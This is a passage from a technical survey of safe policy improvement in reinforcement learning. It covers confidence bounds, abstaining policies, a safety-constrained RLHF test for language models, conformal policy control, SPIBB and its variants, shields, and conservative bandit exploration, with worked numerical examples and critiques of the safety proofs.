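Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to compute the lower bound. The concentration inequality requires no false assumptions but gives loose bounds. Student's t-test gives tighter bounds by assuming that the average of the weighted rewards follows a normal distribution. The bootstrap estimates the distribution of that average by resampling the data 2,000 times. They call an algorithm that uses the t-test or the bootstrap "semi-safe" because it relies on an assumption that is reasonable but usually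 false.

One experiment compared the three bounds on numbers drawn from a skewed distribution that resembles importance-weighted rewards, using 100,000 trials and a permitted error rate of 5%. The concentration inequality never made an error at any sample size from 20 to 2,000, so it was much stricter than necessary. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and rose towards it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% throughout. The t-test was conservative on small samples because most of them miss the rare large values, so a good candidate policy is more likely to fail the test.

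The main experiments used a small grid world, a digital marketing problem built from a large company's data, and Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The performance threshold was the estimated value of the initial policy, with δ = 0.05. On Mountain Car, the concentration inequality never led to a change of policy with 50 episodes, but it produced improvements with 900. With cross-validation, 400 episodes were enough. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. On the grid world, conservative policy iteration, an earlier method with a theoretical safety guarantee, needed more than 1,400 episodes, the most plotted, to make a single change.

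The method can also run repeatedly, using each adopted policy to collect data for the next search. After 200 episodes of Mountain Car, a single search with the t-test or the bootstrap reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated searches reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The better policies visited better parts of the problem, which made it easier to certify further improvements. With the bootstrap, the first certified improvements came after as few as 50 episodes.

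However, the guarantee applies to each round separately, so over ten rounds with δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one bad adoption could be as high as 50%. The repeated experiments also used a variant that keeps old test episodes after a policy change. Those episodes have already influenced which policy comes next, so the proof covers this variant only up to the first change. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting error to be small, and the measured rates support this. Wrong adoptions stayed below 0.6% on Mountain Car and did not occur in the other two problems, but the marketing problem had only ten trials, too few to check a 5% rate.

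### Using the baseline where the evidence is weak

A candidate policy may be clearly better than the baseline for some customers and doubtful for others, and the doubtful cases can make a test of the whole policy fail. *Policy Learning with Abstention* addresses this for decisions between two treatments by letting the learner decline to choose.

The learner divides its training data in half. On one half it finds the policy with the highest estimated value and all policies that score nearly as well. It turns each of these into a policy that decides only where it agrees with the top scorer and abstains elsewhere. It then uses the other half to select the best of these abstaining policies, counting each abstention as the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus. A larger bonus leads to more abstention. Before deployment, the baseline's choice replaces every abstention, and the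 combined policy is tested on separate data.

Abstention makes the test easier to pass because the test measures the difference between the candidate and the baseline. Customers who get the same treatment under both add nothing to that difference and no noise to its estimate. Suppose a treatment adds 0.1 to the outcome for half the customers and has no effect on the rest. A policy that switches everyone to the treatment and one that switches only the half who benefit both gain 0.05 on average, but the estimate for the second has about half the variance and so needs about half the data.

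In the experiments, the learner tried five bonuses between 0 and 0.2 and adopted the first candidate to pass. Each candidate had to pass at the 1% level to keep the total error at 5%. This raises the required margin from 1.64 to 2.33 standard errors, which takes about twice as much data as a single test. Trying several bonuses therefore offsets some of what abstention saves.

The simulated customers had five characteristics, two of which determined how much the treatment helped. The comparisons varied the noise and the quality of the baseline, with samples of 200 to 5,000 customers. The abstaining learner kept its wrong adoptions within the permitted 5%. With 500 customers or fewer, it did worse than a simpler method that chose the policy with the highest estimated value and gave it the same kind of test. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining learner found improvements most often, and its adopted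 policies had the largest average gain. It also did better than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement. All the data were synthetic, and the 5% error rate is approximate because the test relies on a normal approximation.

### A safety test for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test at the end. A separate cost model scores how harmful each answer is, and the developer adopts the trained model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, computed on prompts held back from training, is below a limit.

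They train the model against a stricter constraint than the test applies, because a model that only just met the real limit in training would often fail on new prompts. The stricter constraint adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average cost, and they choose a larger multiple than an ordinary confidence bound would need.

The experiment consisted of 30 trials, each with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training prompts and a permitted 10% chance of returning an unsafe model. None of the trials returned one. If the true chance were 10%, 30 independent trials would all be clean about 4% of the time, but these trials drew on resampled data and so may not have been independent. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment is better evidence that the cautious training works than that the test can catch an unsafe model.

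In another experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model and 4,000 prompts for the test, they tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the test, met the three looser limits but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five. Each limit had a single run. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It judged them more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

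The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, for which the limit of zero has no fixed meaning. The cost model is trained only on which of two answers people found more harmful, so adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well. Safe RLHF used extra training terms that pushed the scores of harmful and harmless answers apart, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. The limit also applies only to an average, and the guarantee assumes that users keep sending the same kinds of prompts. If the test fails, the developer may go back to the original model, which counts as safe in the theory.

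### Limiting the change with conformal policy control

Each of these tests either accepts or rejects the new policy. Conformal policy control, a method from Prinster and colleagues, instead modifies the new policy until its estimated risk is acceptable. It needs a baseline that already meets a limit on expected loss, records of the baseline's actions and losses, and a new policy, which can be trained in any way. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm, such as 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise.

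The method caps how much more likely the new policy can make an action. If π₀ is the baseline and π the new policy, the capped policy chooses action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

min( π(a|x), β × π₀(a|x) ).

A very small β gives the baseline, and a very large β gives the new policy. In the earlier example, the baseline shows the alternative page to 10% of visitors and the new policy would show it to 80%. With β = 2, the minimum is 0.2 for both the default and the alternative, so the capped policy shows each page half the time.

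| β | Visitors who see the alternative | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 or less | 10% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 8 or more | 80% | 6.8% |

Suppose the company's limit is 3%. If it knew the complaint rates, it would choose β = 0.4. It doesn't know them, so it estimates the complaint rate for each β by reweighting the baseline's records. The estimate also includes one imaginary future visitor, who has the largest possible weight and is certain to complain. This visitor raises the estimate more when there are fewer records. With 1,000 records in which complaints occur at their true rates, the company would choose a β of about 0.34 and show the alternative to 14% of visitors. With 100 records, even the baseline's estimate would be about 3.6%, which is above the limit, so the company would make no change.

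The search starts with the smallest β and stops before the first value whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. The order matters because risk may not rise steadily with β when there are many actions. If the company instead picked the largest β that looked safe, it might pick one that looked safe by luck. High-confidence policy improvement avoids the same problem by using a separate test set. Searching upwards lets Prinster and colleagues use one set of records both to choose β and to support the guarantee.

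The company draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability min(1, β × π₀/π). If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example with β = 0.4, it always keeps the default page and keeps the alternative one time in twenty, so it needs about four draws per visitor. It would need fewer than two if it drew from the baseline instead and adjusted the acceptance rule. For a language model, each extra draw means generating and discarding another answer, but users can change the limit later without retraining the model.

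### What the conformal guarantee covers

Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ limit + max(limit, B − limit) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures stability, the average relative change in the chosen β when one record is replaced by another. The extra term can matter when the limit is strict. With a limit of 3%, a maximum loss of 1 and a β that shifts by 1% on average, the guaranteed complaint rate is nearly 4%. The proof also assumes exact weights, which would require summing over every possible order of the past data. In practice, the method treats all past policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

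The guarantee is an average over both the visitors and the records that the company happened to collect. A method that produced a 1% complaint rate with half of all possible sets of records and 5% with the other half would therefore meet a 3% limit. A high-confidence test with δ = 0.05 would not allow this, because it permits a policy above the limit for at most one in twenty sets of records. In exchange, conformal policy control usually allows bolder policies, and it can use a policy that a test would reject outright.

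The experiment on medical questions tested the underlying statistical method with a filter on claims, without the policy cap. The researchers split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers into individual claims and removed every claim whose confidence score was below a threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can raise this share by removing true claims faster than false ones, and standard conformal methods do not allow for that. Over 25 random splits of the data and limits from 0.5% to 10%, the new method kept the average share of false claims within the limit. It retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more.

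The researchers tested the policy cap itself on active learning, where a program chooses which records to label next to improve its predictions. The three datasets concerned robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The program tended to choose records for which its predictions were uncertain, and the researchers had marked many of these as infeasible. With the cap, infeasible choices stayed at the 20% limit, and in some cases the predictions were more accurate than without it. The design favoured this gain in accuracy to some extent, because infeasible records had noisier labels.

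In the sequence design experiment, a small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, scored by an artificial function that imitates protein design. Some strings were infeasible and earned no useful score. Over 20 rounds of training without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%, though Prinster and colleagues had deliberately chosen a training method known to produce many of them. The cap kept the share near the chosen limit. With loose limits, above 60%, the controlled model also found slightly better strings than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. In a fourth experiment, on a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a 40% limit, the cap kept violations below the limit, and the results were as good as without it or better.

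### Fixed divergence penalties

Language model developers usually keep a new model close to the baseline by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the original model's. They subtract a fixed multiple of this divergence from the reward. Chittepu and colleagues use such a penalty alongside their safety constraint.

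The penalty discourages change but doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Suppose one kind of answer rises from 1% to 10% of the total, while all the others shrink in proportion. The divergence is about 0.14 whether the new answers are polite jokes or dangerous medical doses. A developer who wants at most 3% harmful answers therefore has to try several penalty weights, train a model with each and measure the harm. Prinster and colleagues criticise this procedure because finding the right weight requires running policies that may be unsafe. They also cap divergence, but they use the recorded losses to set the cap.

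It is less clear how well the cap would work for long answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If a new model makes each token of an answer 1.1 times as likely as the baseline does, the ratio for the whole answer is about 21 after 32 tokens, the length in the sequence experiment, and about 190 million after 200. A cap strict enough to matter would then reject almost every such answer drawn from the new model, and drawing from the baseline instead would almost never produce one.

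## Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The abstaining learner in the previous section keeps the baseline's choice where the evidence for a change is weak. Other methods extend this idea to MDPs, where the data from a baseline are often uneven because it visits some states constantly and almost never takes some actions. These methods build the new policy state by state, changing the baseline's choices where data are plentiful and keeping them elsewhere.

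### Improving in every plausible model

Many different environments could have produced the same set of records. The percentile criterion, which Laroche and colleagues take from a 2010 paper by Delage and Mannor, considers all of them. It asks for the policy with the highest average value across the possible environments M, weighted by how probable each one is given the records, subject to

Pr( V_M(π) ≥ V_M(π_b) − ζ | records ) ≥ 1 − δ,

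where π_b is the baseline. The earlier definition of safe policy improvement held the environment fixed and treated the records as random. In the percentile criterion, the records are fixed and the environment is uncertain.

An exact solution is intractable, so researchers replace the probability with a set of plausible models. For each state-action pair (a state together with an action taken there), the records give estimated probabilities of the next state. The sum of the absolute differences between these and the true probabilities is at most

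e = √( (2/n) × ln( |S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ),

where n is the number of times the pair appears in the records, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. This holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy that beats the baseline in every model within these bounds therefore beats it in the real environment with at least that probability.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy whose smallest improvement over the baseline is as large as possible:

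max over π of min over M of [ V_M(π) − V_M(π_b) ].

The baseline itself scores zero here, so the solution never scores less than zero.

An older test compares the new policy's value in its worst model with the baseline's value in its best model. Petrik and colleagues give an example where this test rejects a better policy. The new policy changes one well-understood decision and gains 1 for certain. Both policies then face the same uncertain step, which is worth either +10 or −10. The new policy's value is therefore 11 or −9, and the baseline's is 10 or −10. The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better in both cases, and would reject even the baseline compared with itself, because −10 is less than 10.

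The best solution may have to choose actions at random. Suppose two models are plausible. One action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first model and by nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but a policy that takes each half the time gains 0.5 in both models.

Petrik and colleagues prove that finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. In ordinary worst-case planning, an imagined opponent can choose the worst next-state probabilities one state-action pair at a time, working backwards from later states. Here the opponent must choose a single model in which the new policy does badly and the baseline does well. A choice that hurts the new policy in one state may also hurt the baseline, by an amount that depends on the choices in other states. The proof converts a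 logical formula into two MDPs that share these choices, so that finding the worst model would also reveal whether the formula can be true. Even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard.

The problem becomes tractable if the analyst knows exactly where the baseline's own actions lead, because the baseline then has the same value in every model and only an ordinary worst-case problem remains. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this knowledge, on the grounds that most records usually come from the baseline's actions. They tested it on a grid that simulated customers using a website, and averaged the results over 40 runs. With few samples, it improved on the baseline much more than the other methods did, while a policy optimised for the estimated model without a safeguard could be much worse than the baseline. The algorithm also did best in most cases on a battery-trading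 problem, though with only five runs.

Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline sometimes takes each action in every state, the algorithm treats the error as zero everywhere and so offers no protection.

### Keeping the baseline's probabilities

Laroche and colleagues' own method is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. It gives up the search for the best worst case in exchange for a much simpler calculation. It needs the records, the baseline policy and a threshold N, and has three steps:

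1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the records, and mark the pairs with fewer than N visits as rare.
2. Estimate the rewards and next-state probabilities from the records.
3. Find the policy with the highest value in this estimated model, among those that give every rare pair exactly the baseline's probability.

In each state, the third step keeps the baseline's probabilities for the rare actions and gives all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. Changing the policy in one state affects the values of other states, so the algorithm recalculates the values and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

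Laroche and colleagues give an example with one state and four actions, two of them rare. They also describe a relaxed variant, which may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Baseline | Strict variant | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
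| 4 | 4 | Rare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The strict variant keeps the baseline's probabilities of 0.1 on action 1 and 0.2 on action 4. It puts the other 0.7 on action 3, the better of the two well-sampled actions. This raises the estimated value of the state from 2.6 (0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4) to 3.0. A learner with no constraint would always take action 4, whose estimated value of 4 is based on very few records.

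The relaxed variant goes through the actions from the highest estimate to the lowest. Action 4 gets a probability of 0.2, the maximum allowed. Action 3 is well sampled, so it gets the remaining 0.8, and the estimated value of the state is 3.2.

Only the strict variant has a safety proof. Action 1 may look poor because of bad luck in two or three records, and the relaxed variant would then drop a good action. The proof for the strict variant does not require the values of rare actions. It joins each well-sampled action to any rare baseline actions that follow it, up to the next well-sampled choice, and treats them as one longer action. If the baseline collected the data, the records contain at least N samples of each longer action, because the new policy behaves exactly as the baseline did during the rare parts.

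### How many visits the guarantee needs

If every pair has enough visits, the analyst can optimise the policy without copying anything. From a theorem by Petrik and colleagues, Laroche and colleagues derive that the best policy in the estimated model is at most ζ worse than the baseline, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every pair has at least

n = [ 8 × V_max² / (ζ² × (1 − γ)²) ] × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ )

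visits. V_max is a bound on the size of the return, the discounted sum of rewards, and γ is the discount factor.

Consider a small problem with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns between −1 and 1. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction in the formula is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6. The formula therefore requires about 8.2 million visits to each of the 100 state-action pairs. If the baseline reaches some pair only once in 10,000 steps, the records would have to cover about 82 billion steps.

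With SPIBB, only the pairs whose probabilities change need many visits. The theorem for the strict variant gives a shortfall of

ζ = [ 4 × V_max / (1 − γ) ] × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − estimated improvement,

where the last term is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. The constant is larger than before. Without the estimated improvement, which nobody knows in advance, a shortfall of 0.1 requires a threshold of 32.8 million visits.

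The experiments use thresholds such as 5, 10 or 20. At N = 20, the first term of the formula is about 128. Returns in this problem lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 2, and a guarantee of losing at most 128 is uninformative. The threshold would have to be about 82,000 for the first term to fall to 2. At the thresholds people use, the evidence that SPIBB is safe therefore comes from simulations.

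### Results on small problems

Laroche and colleagues ran their main simulation on a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the baseline's value was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. For each of ten dataset sizes, from 10 to 10,000 episodes, they generated 100,000 datasets and trained a policy on each with every method. They reported the average value of these policies and the average of the worst 1%, which shows how a method performs when the data happen to be misleading.

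Optimising the estimated model without safeguards improved on the baseline on average but often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset might contain only one or two examples of them. If one of these ended well by chance, the estimated model predicted that result with certainty.

The relaxed variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs and had one of the two best averages. The strict variant did slightly worse on both measures, and its worst runs fell a little below the baseline when the threshold N was low and the dataset had only 10 episodes. With N = 20, both variants were safe and came close to the optimum on large datasets.

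Two rival methods replace the baseline only if the new policy passes a safety test, and no policy passed it in the comparison. One was robust planning, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value. With the test, it returned the baseline whenever it had fewer than 50,000 episodes, five times the largest dataset in the comparison. Laroche and colleagues therefore also ran it without the test. Its policies then kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful and the reward was reliably zero, instead of moving it toward the goal.

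The other was the reward-adjusted MDP, which subtracts a penalty of κ/√n from the reward of a pair with n visits. In theory, κ should be about 100, but the best setting in the experiment was 0.003. At 0.004 the agent was too cautious to approach the goal, and at 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect. With the best setting and no safety test, the method matched the relaxed variant's average but had some very bad runs on small datasets. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe, at a setting that nominally gave only 10% confidence.

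Laroche and colleagues chose the competing methods' settings using the true value of the resulting policies, which an organisation with only old records can't know. A method that works over a wide range of settings is therefore much more useful in practice, and SPIBB worked over a wider range than the competing methods.

SPIBB's benefit also depends on how good the baseline is. On randomly generated 50-state problems with a poor baseline, optimising the estimated model without safeguards did better than SPIBB on small datasets and was safe, because almost any change was an improvement. With a baseline close to the best policy, only the SPIBB variants avoided unsafe results in the worst 1% of runs.

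### Problems with too many states to count

Counting visits doesn't work when states are continuous, because almost no state appears in the records twice. Laroche and colleagues therefore combined SPIBB with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. They replaced the count for each action with a sum of similarities between the current state and the recorded states where that action was taken. The similarity was 1 for an identical state and fell to 0 at a distance of 1.

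They tested this on a simulated helicopter that had to land near a target without flying too fast, with 300 training runs for each setting. From datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, the ordinary network learned policies worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. The SPIBB version improved the average with any threshold of 1 or more, and the worst 10% with thresholds of 8 or more. The safety theorem doesn't cover this version, and the measure of similarity was chosen to suit the task. The distance between two images, for example, may be a poor guide to whether the same action is safe in both.

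*Deep SPI* (2025) applies safe policy improvement to online deep reinforcement learning, where the agent collects new data as it learns. It uses world models, which are trained to predict what the environment will do next.

### Soft limits and an error in the safety proof

A fixed threshold treats a pair with N − 1 visits very differently from one with N. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces it with a budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

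Σ e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks as the pair gets more visits. Suppose two well-sampled actions have error bounds of 0.1, a rare action has a bound of 1, and ε is 0.1. The policy can move up to 0.5 of the probability from one well-sampled action to the other, because each unit moved costs 0.1 + 0.1. It can move only about 0.09 from a well-sampled action to the rare one, at a cost of 1.1 per unit.

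The method found better policies than SPIBB in experiments, and it was presented as provably safe under an assumption about how uncertainty grows from one step to the next. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the assumption fails in very simple problems. It requires the error bound at the next step to be, on average, less than 1/γ times the current one, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.95, that limit is about 1.05. If a state has a single action that leads to one of two end states with equal probability, the end states split the first state's visits, so each has about half as many. The error bound is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, so it grows on average by a factor of at least √2, or about 1.41. On randomly generated problems with a discount factor above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues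 found no case in which the assumption held for every state-action pair.

Without the assumption, the algorithm may still behave well, but its safety theorem does not apply. Scholl and colleagues fixed the theorem by adding a second condition. In every state, the new policy must choose actions whose average return in the records is at least as high as that of the baseline's choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most ε × G_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. The proof assumes that the recorded returns for each pair are independent of one another.

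They also proposed a variant, without a proof, that counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. In 10,000 runs on each of two benchmarks, it had the best results of all the SPIBB methods, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Methods that penalise uncertain actions, like the reward-adjusted MDP, tended to have better averages, while methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce.

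SPIBB worked best in these comparisons with thresholds of 7 and 10. Scholl and colleagues then asked what happens if the settings must make the guarantee meaningful. They used Wet Chicken, a benchmark with 25 states in which a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over the edge. The baseline's value was 29.5 and the best possible was 43.1. They wanted to guarantee a value of at least 21.5, which is no more than 8 below the baseline.

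SPIBB required about 2 million visits per pair for this, so they left it out of the test. (They give a threshold of 1.83 million for δ = 0.05, but that is the figure for δ = 0.95. The correct one is 2.07 million.) They tested the repaired soft method with two error bounds, one based on Hoeffding's inequality and one that also uses the variance of the returns. They compared both versions with DUIPI, an older method that subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value.

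| Recorded steps | Repaired method, Hoeffding | Repaired method, variance-based | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The middle columns are averages over the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. With 10,000 steps, a fairly large dataset for 25 states, all three methods barely moved from the baseline. With a million steps, DUIPI gained the most and had a tight lower bound. But DUIPI assumes that action values follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between the estimates, so its bound is only approximate. The settings allowed bounds to fail in 1% of runs, but none did, so the bounds were probably looser than necessary.

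### Reducing the data requirement

Much of the 8.2 million comes from the term 2^|S|, which appears because the error bound has to cover every possible group of next states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by rewriting each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. With ten possible next states, the first question is whether the next state is state 1. If it isn't, the second question is whether it is state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so its error is easier to bound. This rewriting is only for the proof and doesn't change the algorithm.

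The logarithm in the formula becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), which grows much more slowly with the number of states. In the 25-state example, the threshold for SPIBB falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million. With 100 states and δ = 0.1, it falls from about 100 million to 21 million. Wienhöft and colleagues reduce the threshold further by using the beta distribution to bound the error of each yes-or-no estimate, but with 100 states it is still more than 10 million visits per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

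To measure the gain, they ran SPIBB with an ordinary small threshold, calculated the shortfall that the old theorem allowed, and found the smaller threshold that gave the same shortfall under the new theorem. In the 25-state example, a threshold of 20 would fall to about 11. On the grid, the version based on the beta distribution needed about half as much data as standard SPIBB to start improving on the baseline. However, both thresholds give the same vacuous guarantee, a loss of no more than 128. The experiment therefore shows that a lower threshold can work well in practice, but a user could have tried one without the theorem.

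Knowledge of the environment can save much more data. On an icy floor, a robot may slip with the same unknown probability on every square. Standard SPIBB estimates that probability separately for each square and direction. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools the records of all square-direction pairs whose probabilities follow the same formula. If twenty such squares have 10 visits each, the estimate for each square uses all 200 visits. The analyst has to know which pairs share a formula but doesn't need to know the probabilities.

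They also remove some actions before looking at any data. For each state, they calculate the value the agent can guarantee even if every random event turns out as badly as possible, and for each action, its value if every event turns out as well as possible. If an action's best case is below the guaranteed value, no optimal policy takes it. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, an action that leads straight to a loss of 10 on every later step has a best case close to −200, so the agent can discard it if another action guarantees zero.

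In experiments with 1,024 repetitions, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on the grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by about as much in Pac-Man, and the two techniques together worked best in a taxi problem. A third technique, which used a general-purpose logic solver to find more actions to remove, was too slow. One solver took six hours to show that a single pair could not be removed, and another stopped without an answer after twelve.

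Pooling can make the worst runs worse because a wrong estimate affects every pair in the group. In three of the five problems, the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with standard SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 visits suppressed this effect in rock-paper-scissors. It also cut the loss that the theorem allows from 41 to 19, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the threshold. The method still depends on the assumed structure being correct. If one corner of the floor is more slippery than the rest, the estimate there will be wrong even though the pooled count is high.

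### When nobody knows the baseline's probabilities

SPIBB can copy the baseline only if the analyst knows its probabilities. When nobody knows them, as in the earlier hospital example, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates them from the records.

The simplest estimate of the baseline policy is the share of visits to a state in which each action was taken. This estimate is least accurate in states with few visits, where SPIBB copies the baseline most. If doctors choose a drug for 2% of patients of some kind and the records contain 20 such patients, there is a 67% chance that the drug never appears. The copied policy would then never use it. The new policy would copy what the doctors happened to do with those 20 patients, which may be slightly worse or better than their usual practice.

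### Adding a shield

Galesloot and colleagues add a shield to SPIBB to stop it from copying the baseline's dangerous actions. The shield removes actions with too high a risk of leading to an unsafe state. Shields usually require a model of the environment, but this one uses the records instead. The analyst must also specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

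They first calculate an interval for each transition probability, wide enough that, with 90% probability, every interval contains the true value. For each action, they then find the lowest probability, over all models within the intervals, of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the action if the corresponding risk is above a limit. The shield also changes the baseline, by dividing the probability of blocked actions equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline, so its guarantee of improvement is relative to the shielded baseline and not the original.

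Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks, with SPIBB thresholds between 3 and 7 and baselines estimated from the data. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally did better than the same methods without a shield, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. With large datasets, the difference mostly disappeared. The largest gain was in a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

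Part of this gain probably comes from the extra information about unsafe states and possible transitions, which the unshielded methods did not have. The intervals are wide when data are scarce. In a problem with 64 states, four actions and three possible next states for each state-action pair, 20 visits to a pair give an interval of about ±0.49 around an estimated probability. With intervals this wide, often no action in a state can meet the limit. The shield then allows the action that comes closest, along with others of similar risk, and the safety theorem doesn't apply to that state.

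Even where the theorem applies, the limit applies only to the risk from each state onwards, not to risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the limit is 20% and an action has a 10% chance of sending the agent into a hole and otherwise leaves it where it was, with a completely safe route still available. The shield allows the action because the agent could take the safe route next. But the shield also allows a policy that repeats the action five times, which has a 41% chance of falling into the hole.

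## Exploring while staying close to the baseline's performance

Methods that learn from the baseline's records cannot evaluate an action the baseline never takes. To learn about such an action, the company has to try it on real visitors. The conservative constraint allows these trials as long as the running total of expected rewards never falls below the required minimum. In each round, algorithms for conservative exploration decide whether the company can run a trial without violating that constraint.

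### The safety budget

The safety budget after t rounds is the amount by which the total exceeds the constraint:

Zₜ = V(π₁) + … + V(πₜ) − (1 − α) × t × V0.

The constraint holds as long as Zₜ is never negative. In the running example, a visit to the default page adds 0.05 to the budget, a visit to the best page adds 0.15, and a visit to a page that never works subtracts 0.45.

The company can't calculate the true budget, because it doesn't know how well the alternatives work. Wu and colleagues therefore use a lower bound on it in their algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"). Each round has four steps:

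1. Calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound on the success rate of every page.
2. Propose the page with the highest upper bound.
3. Calculate the budget that would remain after showing this page, using the lower bounds for it and for all earlier trials.
4. Show the page if the result is zero or more. Otherwise show the default.

The second step is optimistic. A page can have a high upper bound because it has done well or because few visitors have seen it, so the rule keeps returning to pages that might still be the best. The third step is pessimistic, and the constraint holds whenever all the confidence bounds hold.

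At the first visit, the algorithm proposes an untried page, whose lower bound is zero. Showing it would put the budget at −0.45, so the visitor sees the default and the budget rises to 0.05. After nine default visits it reaches 0.45, and the tenth visitor sees the new page. This returns the guaranteed budget to zero, so the next trial requires nine more default visits. Trying all ten alternatives once takes 100 visits, 90 of which show the default.

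The true budget is usually larger than the guaranteed one. If the best page succeeds with 60% of visitors and the other nine with 20%, the true budget after those 100 visits is 2.4, enough for five more trials of a useless page. The algorithm can't use it, because it learns almost nothing about a page from one visitor. With the simplest confidence interval that Wu and colleagues give, and δ = 0.05, a page with a measured success rate of 60% keeps a lower bound of zero for its first 107 visitors. Its trials still count as a net loss until about 2,600 visitors have seen it. Wu and colleagues also give a tighter interval, which works better in practice. As a page's lower bound rises, step 3 also revalues its earlier trials, which returns some of the budget they used.

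A simpler method, BudgetFirst, shows the default until the budget covers the largest total loss that ordinary UCB is likely to incur, then runs UCB without further checks. For ten alternatives and 10,000 visits, that loss is on the order of √(10 × 10,000), or about 316, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the budget grows by 0.05 per visit, the company would show the default about 6,300 times before trying anything else. Conservative UCB can start exploring at the tenth visit, and in simulations with α = 0.1 its average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

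### Pages with features in common

Conservative UCB estimates each page's success rate separately. If pages share parts, a visit to one can also provide information about others. Suppose the company builds its ten pages from five headlines and two pictures, and each page's success rate is the sum of a contribution from its headline and one from its picture. The ten rates then depend on only six independent numbers.

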